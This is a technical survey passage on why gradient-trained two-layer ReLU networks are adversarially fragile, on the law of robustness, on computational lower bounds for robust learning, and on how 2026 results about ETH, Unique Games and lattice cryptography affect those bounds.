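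Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate the conflict with d training inputs, where x_i has a single nonzero coordinate, the i-th, equal to √d. Half the labels are +1 and half are −1. Two networks with one unit per example fit these data:

- Σ y_j σ(2x_j/√d − 1)
- Σ y_j σ(x_j/√d)

Here x_j is the j-th coordinate of the input. Both networks output exactly y_i at the i-th example. In the network with biases, all other units are well below their switching points at that example, and no perturbation shorter than √d/2 (14 for d = 784) changes the predicted class. The network without biases has smaller weights, but every example is exactly at the switching point of all the other units. An adversary can therefore slightly raise the outputs of all 392 units of the opposite class together, and a perturbation of length about 1.4 changes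 the predicted class.

The general theorem concerns N training inputs of length √d that are nearly orthogonal. A network with one unit per example, each with a suitable negative bias, is robust to perturbations of order √d. If each label makes up at least a fixed fraction of the data, however, gradient flow instead converges, whenever it fits the data, to a network that misclassifies every training example after a perturbation of length O(√(d/N)). This perturbation is a multiple of Σ y_i x_i, subtracted from positive examples and added to negative ones.

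This direction works because of the optimality conditions, which make every hidden weight vector a combination of the training inputs with constrained signs. In units with a positive output weight, positive examples have nonnegative coefficients and negative examples have nonpositive ones. In units with a negative output weight, the signs are reversed. Subtracting Σ y_i x_i therefore lowers the input to every unit with a positive output weight and raises the input to every unit with a negative one. Since the direction depends only on the data, it works against every network to which gradient flow could converge, whatever the width or starting point.

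The theorem covers only training examples, and their number, N, must be small. For orthogonal inputs with d = 784, it applies to at most 261 examples. For random inputs, N can be only of order √d and the perturbation then has length of order d^(1/4), both up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with up to d^1.5 random examples, Vardi and colleagues found that perturbations in the same direction, much shorter than √d, still made the network misclassify every example whose output was within 10% of the smallest. These examples made up at least 92% of the data. The results were almost the same for network widths from 100 to 8,000.

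### Clustered data and a different activation

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi et al., 2023) extends the argument to new inputs and much larger samples. The data form m Gaussian clusters with nearly orthogonal centres μ_j of length √d, and all points in a cluster have the same label. About m·log² d examples are enough for gradient flow to converge to a network that classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. But if each label has a constant fraction of the clusters, a perturbation of length O(√(d/m)) along Σ y_j μ_j changes the predicted label of nearly all new inputs.

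Here too a robust network exists, with one unit per cluster. Each unit has weight vector 4μ_j/d and bias −2, so an input normally activates only the unit of its own cluster. The trained network instead responds to all m cluster directions at once, much as the linear classifier with weight vector Σ y_j μ_j/d does. With 25 orthogonal clusters and d = 10,000, an adversary starting at a cluster centre has to move a distance of 50 to flip the robust network, but only 20 to flip the linear classifier. The ratio of these distances grows like √m. If the clusters are tight, even predicting the label of the nearest training example is robust up to a distance of order √d, so neither the data nor a shortage of examples explains the trained network's lack of robustness.

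Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, propose to fix this by replacing the activation σ(w·x) with σ(w·x)^p/‖w‖₂^(p−1). For inputs of length 1, this multiplies the usual ReLU output by the (p − 1)-th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. A unit therefore responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from w, which encourages it to align with a single cluster during training.

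Let the cluster centres be orthogonal and of length 1, and compare the classifiers

F(x) = Σ y_j σ(μ_j·x)^p

for p = 1 and p = 2. Start at a positive centre. A perturbation of length δ can lower the overlap with this centre by some amount a and raise the overlaps with the negative centres by amounts b_j, where a² + Σ b_j² ≤ δ². For p = 1, the adversary can spread the perturbation evenly over m/2 negative centres, so that many tiny overlaps add up. A length of √(2/m) is then enough. For p = 2, the overlaps are squared before they are added, and

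F ≥ (1 − a)² − Σ b_j² ≥ (1 − a)² + a² − δ² ≥ 1/2 − δ².

The answer is therefore safe for every δ below √(1/2), or about 0.71. Two centres are √2 apart, so no classifier can guarantee more than half that distance for both labels.

Min and Vidal prove that, with high probability, noisy inputs from the clusters have almost the same robustness for every p ≥ 2. They only conjecture that training finds this classifier, assuming small random initial weights and p from 3 up to some limit. If p is too large, nearly all hidden outputs and gradients vanish and training stalls. Their experiments support the conjecture, and two-layer networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks on real data.

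### Directions that the data never use

If the training inputs lie in a linear subspace, the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight vector w_j is a linear combination of those inputs. Gradient descent therefore leaves the component of w_j orthogonal to the subspace at its random starting value. As with linear classifiers on such data, removing this component from every weight vector would make the network immune to all perturbations orthogonal to the subspace without changing its outputs on the data.

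Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show how an adversary can exploit the leftover weights. If the number of dimensions orthogonal to the data is a constant fraction of d, and the number of active units that oppose the current answer is a constant fraction of k, then an orthogonal perturbation of length O(|f(x)|) flips the answer at x. The direction of this perturbation is the same for all inputs, up to sign. Training with the logistic loss barely increases the size of an output that is already large, so |f(x)| is typically much smaller than the input's length √d, at least for the training examples with the smallest outputs.

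The proof requires ℓ to be larger than about 32k·log(k²d), which for 784 inputs allows at most three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their technique. Their lower bound on the orthogonal part of the gradient doesn't need the condition, but a large gradient alone does not prove that a small perturbation flips the answer.

Two simple changes shrink the leftover weights orthogonal to the data subspace. Starting with a variance of order 1/d² instead of 1/d reduces the orthogonal gradient to at most 1/√d. Weight decay multiplies the orthogonal component of the weights by a constant below 1 at every step. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. The distance to adversarial examples increased for orthogonal and unrestricted attacks, but hardly increased for attacks within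 the data subspace.

### How many units a smooth fit needs

Some networks are fragile because they are too small for their training set. In 2020, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured a law of robustness for two-layer networks. Take N random inputs on the unit sphere and give each a random label of 1 or −1. With high probability, every network with k hidden units that fits these labels should have an ℓ2-Lipschitz constant L of at least

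c·√(N/k)

for some constant c > 0, however large its weights are. A fit with constant L would then need about one unit per example, much as in the capacity bound of Gao and colleagues. A network with only about N/d units, which has enough parameters to fit the labels, would have L of order √d, or 28 for 784 inputs.

Bubeck and Sellke proved a more general law in 2021, but only for networks whose weights are at most polynomially large. Some such condition is necessary for deeper networks, because they also constructed three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proves that two-layer ReLU networks need no condition on the weights. For d ≥ 3,

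L ≥ c·√(N/(k·log(CkNd)))

with high probability, where C is another constant. The network does not have to fit the labels exactly: a mean squared error of at most 1/2 is enough. The result holds for every continuous piecewise-linear activation, with constants that depend on its number of pieces.

Arbitrary weights are hard to handle because large weights can cancel and leave a smooth function. Shmalo shows that this cannot happen with ReLU units once all units that switch on the same hyperplane are merged. At almost every point of a remaining hyperplane, only one unit switches, and the slope of f jumps there by exactly that unit's coefficient. If f has Lipschitz constant L, its slope cannot jump by more than 2L, which bounds the coefficient. On the sphere, the bound is weaker for hyperplanes that cut off only a small cap.

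After this rewriting, about e^(kd·log(CkNd)) functions are enough to approximate all networks with k units and Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions, each such function stays within about L/√d of its average on most of the sphere, so the probability that a fixed one fits random labels is at most about e^(−cNd/L²). One of these functions can therefore fit the labels only if kd·log(CkNd) is at least of order Nd/L². The factor d cancels, which gives the stated bound.

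It is not known whether the logarithm is necessary, and the conjecture remains open for most other activations. The argument relies on kinks, and with smooth activations the weights can grow without limit while the function stays smooth. In the other direction, Shmalo constructs a ReLU network with 2N units and constant L for well-separated inputs in high dimensions, so a width of order N is sufficient for such inputs.

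The law depends on noise in the labels. The clustered data of Frei and colleagues have no label noise, and a robust network for them needs only one unit per cluster, regardless of the number of examples. When the labels are noisy, a smooth fit can be robust on the training set but not on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network that fits the labels exactly has robust squared loss of at most L²δ² on the training set, but its loss on new examples is at least the variance of the label noise. A large width makes a smooth fit possible but does not ensure that training finds one. On clustered data, gradient flow converges to fragile networks at every width.

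## Lower bounds for the general case

A classifier that withstands perturbations is also accurate without them, so robust learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning. It can be intractable because ordinary learning already is, or because the adversary adds further difficulty. Lower bounds of both kinds exist, some for specially built tasks and some for two-layer networks.

### Tasks that are hard only because of the adversary

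In the 2019 version of *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck and colleagues construct two tasks that a linear classifier solves and for which a robust classifier also exists. They prove that no efficient SQ algorithm can find a robust classifier for one task and, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm of any kind can find one for the other.

The SQ task starts from two distributions on the real line that have the same low-order moments, but the values of one are separated from the values of the other. For example, let one variable be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the other be 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard Gaussian. They first differ in the fourth moment, which is 1 for the first and 3 for the second, and their values are at least 0.73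 apart. In general, the zeros of two successive Hermite polynomials give distributions on r and r + 1 points that match the Gaussian moments up to order 2r − 1. Their values are at least of order 1/√r apart, and adding a little noise gives them smooth densities.

To hide this difference, Bubeck and colleagues choose m secret perpendicular directions in d dimensions. The coordinate along each secret direction follows the r-point distribution in one class and the (r + 1)-point distribution in the other. All other coordinates are Gaussian. Inputs from different classes are typically a distance of order √(m/r) apart, because they differ in most of the m directions. There are exponentially many choices of directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, and a query that gives information about one choice gives almost none about the others. An SQ algorithm therefore needs exponentially many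 queries to classify better than chance, even if the error in the answers is exponentially small, although exhaustive search needs only O(d) examples.

Ordinary learning becomes easy when the inputs have one more coordinate that is 0 in one class and a small positive number in the other, because logistic regression or a support vector machine can then separate the classes. An adversary whose perturbation radius exceeds that number can erase the difference, which leaves the learner with the hard task. The robust classifier tolerates perturbations of any chosen constant length, or even of length (log d)^0.49, while the inputs have length about √d.

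The robust classifier for this task can be a two-layer ReLU network. The values of the two distributions alternate along the line, so a piecewise-linear function g with 4r kinks can equal 1 near the values of one and −1 near the values of the other. The network computes the sum of g(u·x) over the m secret directions u. On almost every input, at least 90% of the terms have the right sign and size 1, so the sum has the right sign and size at least 0.8m. The slope of g is of order √r, and a perturbation of length δ changes the sum by at most order δ√(rm). Flipping the sign therefore takes a perturbation of length of order √(m/r), which is the best possible up to a constant. The network has 4mr units, a small power of d, but knowing that it exists does not help an SQ learner.

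Algorithms outside the SQ model could still succeed. Bubeck and colleagues considered this unlikely, because the only known problems with exponential SQ hardness and a polynomial-time algorithm involved linear equations over finite fields. Zadik and colleagues found further exceptions in 2021 by applying lattice basis reduction to real-valued data. Their method needs almost noiseless data, whereas the noise in this task has standard deviation about 1/r.

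### A trapdoor and its repair

The cryptographic task is hard for all efficient learners. It uses a pseudorandom generator, which expands a random seed of d/2 bits into d bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. One class consists of the generator's outputs and the other of random strings. There are only 2^(d/2) outputs, so a random string almost certainly differs from each of them in at least 10% of its bits. A robust classifier therefore exists, but no efficient algorithm can compute it, even with full knowledge of the generator.

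If the generator has a trapdoor, anyone who knows the secret can compute the classifier efficiently. Bubeck and colleagues use the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, whose secret is two primes p and q, each congruent to 3 modulo 4. It maps the seed to a square modulo pq, then repeatedly takes the one square root that is itself a square, and outputs the last bit of each root. For p = 7 and q = 11, starting from 4 gives the roots 9, 25, 16 and 4, and the bits 1, 1, 0, 0. Squaring modulo a large pq is easy without the factors, but taking square roots requires them.

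In this task, one class consists of seeds followed by their outputs. Someone who knows the primes p and q can recompute the output from the seed and compare it with the one given. A learner who could do much better than chance would refute the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo pq from similar-looking non-squares without knowing p and q.

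If the adversary changes a few bits of the seed in the original construction, the recomputed output no longer matches, so the efficient classifier is not robust. Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan noticed this flaw, as Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge, and repaired it by encoding the whole string with an error-correcting code. The classifier first rounds each coordinate to 0 or 1 and decodes the result. Changing one bit takes a perturbation of at least 1/2 in that coordinate, so a perturbation of Euclidean length δ changes at most 4δ² bits. A code that corrects a constant fraction of errors therefore gives robustness at a radius of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant.

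Degwekar and colleagues also weakened the assumption to the existence of one-way functions, which is enough because they yield pseudorandom functions, whose values look random to anyone without the secret key. One construction labels a random string with such a function, gives the learner an encoded version of the string, and adds a coordinate that reveals the label. Another relies on the difficulty of learning parities from noisy labels. In both constructions the robust classifier has to decode, and no small two-layer network is known to do this for a suitable code.

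### The objection that these tasks are artificial

A collection of photographs would not contain encrypted labels. Bubeck and colleagues call hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and add that there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images.

The extra coordinate is the less serious part of the objection, because real data also contain weak signals that predict the label but that an adversary can erase. In the sparse-coding model of Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, a linear classifier can add up many small coordinates and be accurate but fragile. Adversarial training still succeeds in this model, so the difficulty of robust learning must come from the rest of the input rather than from the presence of such signals.

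For the SQ task, that difficulty depends on the classes agreeing exactly in all their low-order moments, which there is no reason to expect in natural data. If the class means differed by β along even one secret direction, order d/β² examples would reveal it. For the cryptographic tasks, the theorem that a sufficiently hard task yields a one-way function gives a similar reason to doubt that the difficulty arises in natural data.

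The constructions therefore rule out a general method that finds an efficient robust classifier whenever one exists and the sample is large enough. An algorithm guaranteed to find such a classifier must use some property of its data that these tasks lack. The constructions are weaker evidence about whether robust classification of images is hard.

### Two-layer networks that are hard to learn at all

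Some lower bounds for two-layer networks hold even without an adversary. Let the inputs be d random bits, each 1 or −1, and let the label be the product of m bits at secret positions. For m = 2, the strip network |x1 + x2| − 1 computes this label, which is 1 if the bits agree and −1 if they differ. For larger m, a zigzag function of the sum of the m bits computes it with m ReLU units, alternating between 1 and −1 at the possible sums −m, −m + 2, …, m. The sum has to change by at least 1 before the output's sign can flip, so the data are robustly realizable at every ℓ∞ radius below 1/m and every ℓ2 radius below 1/√m.

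The secret positions are very hard for an SQ learner to find. Any query h(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 is the sum of a part that does not depend on the label and a part y·g(x), where g also takes values between −1 and 1. Only the average of y·g(x) depends on the secret positions. The products for different sets of positions are orthogonal, so the squares of these averages sum to at most 1 over all possible sets. For a tolerance τ, at most 1/τ² sets therefore give an average larger than τ in absolute value. For all other sets, the learner may receive the answer it would get if the labels were coin flips.

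With 784 bits and m = 4, there are about 15.6 billion possible sets of positions, and a query with tolerance 0.01 rules out at most 10,000 of them. The learner may therefore need more than 1.5 million queries. This number grows like d^m for fixed m. But the bound applies only to SQ algorithms. Gaussian elimination modulo 2 finds the positions from little more than d examples, and the learner can then write down the robust zigzag network.

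For Gaussian inputs, Goel, Gollakota and colleagues proved in 2020 that SQ learners need superpolynomial time to learn classifiers based on two-layer networks, including ReLU networks. The exponent of d in their bound is of order log k. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues raised it to order k in the same year, using a network that depends on only two directions. Its k weight vectors are spaced evenly around a circle in a secret plane, and its output weights alternate between 1 and −1. For k = 4 this gives

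σ(x1) − σ(x2) + σ(−x1) − σ(−x2) = |x1| − |x2|,

whose sign divides the plane into four sectors. When k is a multiple of 4, the sign of the network alternates over k equal sectors.

Rotating the plane by 1/k of a full turn reverses every label. Along a circle, the label is therefore a sum of waves of frequency k/2 or higher. A polynomial of degree below k/2 contains only lower frequencies, so it has no correlation with the label. Two random planes in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, and the correlation between their labels is at most about that overlap raised to the power k/2. An SQ learner therefore needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of d^(−Ω(k)), which corresponds to d^(Ω(k)) examples.

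This lower bound is for learning from the sign of f. If the learner sees the real-valued output, the bound applies only to algorithms that use correlational queries, which average the label times a function of the input. In 2023, Diakonikolas and Kane gave an algorithm that learns k ReLU units from real-valued outputs in time (dk/ε)^(O(k)), which nearly matches the correlational bound. Algorithms that are not limited to correlational queries can avoid an exponent on d that grows with k. For networks without biases and with bounded weights, Chen, Klivans and Meka gave one in 2020 whose running time is a fixed power of d times a function of the other parameters. It selects examples with large outputs and looks for directions in which their inputs have unusual variance, which is not a correlational query.

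### Hardness from local generators

Assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist, Daniely and Vardi proved in 2021 that no efficient algorithm can learn two-layer ReLU networks under arbitrary input distributions once k grows with d, however slowly. Their result also covers improper learners and algorithms outside the SQ model. A local pseudorandom generator computes each output bit by applying a fixed rule P to only a constant number ℓ of the seed's n bits, whose positions are public.

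The learner's input lists the positions behind one output bit, and the label is that output bit. The input consists of ℓ blocks of n coordinates, each with a single 1 that marks a position. The seed is hidden in the network's weights. For every pattern b of ℓ bits, let M_b(x) count the marked seed bits that disagree with b. This count is a linear function of x. The network

f(x) = Σ σ(1 − M_b(x)) − 1/2,

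where the sum runs over all patterns b that P maps to 1, therefore equals 1/2 if the output bit is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0. It has at most 2^ℓ hidden units. A learner that predicted new labels better than chance would distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

A learner that uses n^s examples can break only generators that produce more than n^s bits, and generators with larger s require larger ℓ. The theorem therefore requires k to grow, although Daniely and Vardi also derive weaker lower bounds for constant k.

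Klivans and Sherstov gave similar evidence from lattice problems in 2006. They showed that if certain problems on general lattices are hard, no efficient learner, proper or improper, can learn intersections of d^c halfspaces for any constant c > 0. A network with d^c threshold units can compute such an intersection.

### Whether a robust network makes learning easier

A lower bound for ordinary learning carries over to robust learning only if the hard data still have a robust classifier. If some network fits a finite set of examples, such a classifier always exists at a small enough radius, because a slight shift of the network's constant c keeps every example off the boundary. The promise of robustness therefore restricts the data only when the radius is reasonably large.

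The parity task remains SQ-hard at an ℓ2 radius of nearly 1/√m. The network built from a local generator is robust at a radius of order 1/√d for constant ℓ, because a perturbation of length δ changes each M_b by at most δ√d. The sector classifier's boundary lies in k/2 hyperplanes, so a Gaussian input falls within δ of the boundary with probability at most 0.4kδ, or about 3% for k = 8 and δ = 0.01. An SQ learner still needs a number of examples whose exponent grows with k.

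Strict robust realizability can invalidate this last lower bound. Suppose the data source discards every Gaussian input within δ of the boundary. The discarded inputs lie closer than average to the centre of the secret plane, so the remaining ones have slightly more variance in that plane than in other directions. The excess is of order kδ, so on the order of d/(kδ)² examples are enough to find the plane from the covariance matrix, and the exponent of d no longer grows with k. A more careful choice of distribution might make the plane hard to find again. The parity task shows that robust realizability does not always help SQ learners.

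A large margin around every hidden unit makes learning tractable when the number of threshold units is fixed. Suppose the inputs lie in the unit ball and no example is within ρ of any unit's hyperplane. An online halfspace learner can then reproduce a unit's on/off outputs with margin ρ/2 after O(1/ρ²) corrections. Its final weight vector depends only on the list of examples that caused corrections and the unit's outputs on them.

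A robust learner can therefore try every combination of such lists for the k units, solving a linear program each time to find output weights that fit the labels. When the lists are right, the program has a solution, and no perturbation shorter than ρ/2 switches any unit on any training example. The search takes time N^(O(k/ρ²)) times a polynomial in d. Because a short list of examples and a choice of output rule determine the learned network, a sample size N polynomial in k, 1/ρ and 1/ε is enough, regardless of d.

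This assumption is stronger than robust realizability, since an adversary may be able to switch a unit without changing the answer. It is also consistent with the lower bounds. Scaled to the unit ball, the parity task has a margin of 1/√(md), the generator task one of order 1/√d, and the SQ task of Bubeck and colleagues at most about (log d)^0.49/√d, so the exponent k/ρ² grows at least nearly linearly with d. The error-correcting codes allow a constant margin, but no small two-layer network is known to achieve it.

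### What each bound rules out

Some lower bounds apply only to learners that must output a particular kind of function. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that fitting a network of three threshold units is NP-hard. Khot and Saket strengthened this in 2008 by showing that, unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can take examples that an intersection of two halfspaces fits perfectly and find a function of any fixed number of halfspaces that classifies them noticeably better than guessing.

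The table sorts the main bounds by the algorithms they exclude.

| Excluded algorithms | Problem | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack-or-certify with any finite γ | ReLU networks with output weights of both signs | P ≠ NP |
| Exact attack in time F(d) times a polynomial | Two-layer ReLU networks | W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable |
| ℓ∞ attack-or-certify with constant γ | Quadratic networks | NP ≠ RP |
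| Proper learners polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/ρ, within a constant factor of the best ℓ2 margin error | Halfspaces with arbitrary label noise | NP ≠ RP |
| Learners that output a function of a fixed number of halfspaces | Intersections of two halfspaces | NP ≠ RP |
| SQ learners with fewer than d^(Ω(k)) examples | Signs of k-unit ReLU networks, Gaussian inputs | None |
| Efficient SQ learners, with robustness required | The moment-matching task | None |
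| All efficient learners | Two-layer ReLU networks with k growing with d | Local pseudorandom generators |
| All efficient learners, with robustness required | Tasks with an efficient robust classifier | One-way functions |

The bounds on attacks do not apply to learners. For example, a proper learner for quadratic networks achieves γ = 3.2 on robustly realizable data.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

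The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) stated that 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that decides satisfiability, for clauses of any fixed length, in time

2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n)))

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. According to Computational Complexity, it even counts the satisfying assignments. The exponent divided by n tends to zero, which contradicts ETH, but it does so very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, log log n/√(log n) is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 2^100 variables.

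Several independent proofs now exist. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that one by Mazor and Pass takes 18 pages and uses only elementary methods.

Gap-ETH fails along with ETH, because an algorithm that solves 3-SAT exactly also solves its gap version. The bound on the running time of proper ℓ∞ learners for halfspaces and the claim that the exponent d in the exact search over activation regions is optimal are therefore no longer supported, though both may still be true.

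NP-hardness results assume only P ≠ NP, or NP ≠ RP when the reduction or the learner is randomized. The new algorithm is far from polynomial time, so it does not affect them. It also doesn't speed up every problem in NP, because a reduction to 3-SAT may add many variables. As Computational Complexity points out, a comparable speedup for every NP problem would need a 3-SAT algorithm with running time 2^(n^(o(1))). The new algorithm doesn't affect SQ bounds either, because they don't depend on any hypothesis.

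W[1]-hardness is now slightly weaker evidence of intractability. The class M[1] lies between the fixed-parameter tractable problems and W[1]. A typical problem in it is 3-SAT with p·log n variables, where p is the parameter and n is the length of the input. Theorists proved in the early 2000s that ETH fails exactly when all problems in M[1] are fixed-parameter tractable, so the refutation of ETH implies that they all are. It does not give a fixed-parameter algorithm for finding a clique of p vertices, which is W[1]-hard. The W[1]-hardness theorems in the table remain correct, but ETH no longer provides a reason to believe that W[1]-hard problems are intractable.

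### After the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns systems of constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of either variable determines the value the other must take. It states that for every η > 0 there is some k such that, when each variable can take k values, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − η of the constraints from systems where no assignment satisfies more than a fraction η. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that, along with its October 6, 2026 proof of the conjecture, OpenAI released proofs of optimal hardness of approximation for Max-Cut and all constraint satisfaction problems that do not rely on the conjecture.

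This proof strengthened lower bounds, whereas the refutation of ETH removed support from them. P ≠ NP is now enough to support the factor of 1.138 for attacking cut networks, Khot and O'Donnell's limit on beating a random cut, and the result that agnostic learners cannot find a polynomial threshold function with 51% accuracy even when one with 99% accuracy exists. None of these results covers improper learners.

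### Cryptographic assumptions in late 2026

The new satisfiability algorithm does affect local generators. Each output bit imposes a constraint on ℓ bits of the seed, and this constraint can be written as at most 2^ℓ clauses of length ℓ. The algorithm can therefore recover the seed in time 2^(o(n)), so no local generator with constant ℓ has fully exponential security. Daniely and Vardi assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm breaks the generator, so their lower bound still holds. A stronger claim, that learning takes time exponential in the seed length, could no longer be based on these generators.

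On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for lattices with a particular algebraic structure. It runs in time n^(O(log n)) for structures of degree n and fixed rank, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group reports that Anthropic found no improvement in classical attacks, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, and that other results in the release strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Klivans and Sherstov's learning bound uses general lattices, which lack this structure, so the attack does not apply to it. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) describes the problems on generic lattices as "apparently still standing".

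Some classical attacks also build on the refutation of ETH. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a derivation written largely by ChatGPT, with extensions to unstructured lattices. Under the paper's assumptions, the attack on the main structured problem takes slightly less than exponential time. A polynomial-time learner would require a far larger improvement.

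The Blum–Blum–Shub task is hard only if factoring is hard, because anyone who can factor pq can recognize squares modulo pq. Shor's quantum algorithm factors efficiently, so the lower bound applies only to classical learners. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", without naming the systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the accompanying guidance does not say that any algorithm has been broken, and that it suggests 3,072-bit RSA, which also relies on factoring, as a possible stopgap. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

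An efficient classical factoring algorithm would invalidate only this construction. The task that Degwekar and colleagues base on one-way functions would still be hard if any one-way function exists.
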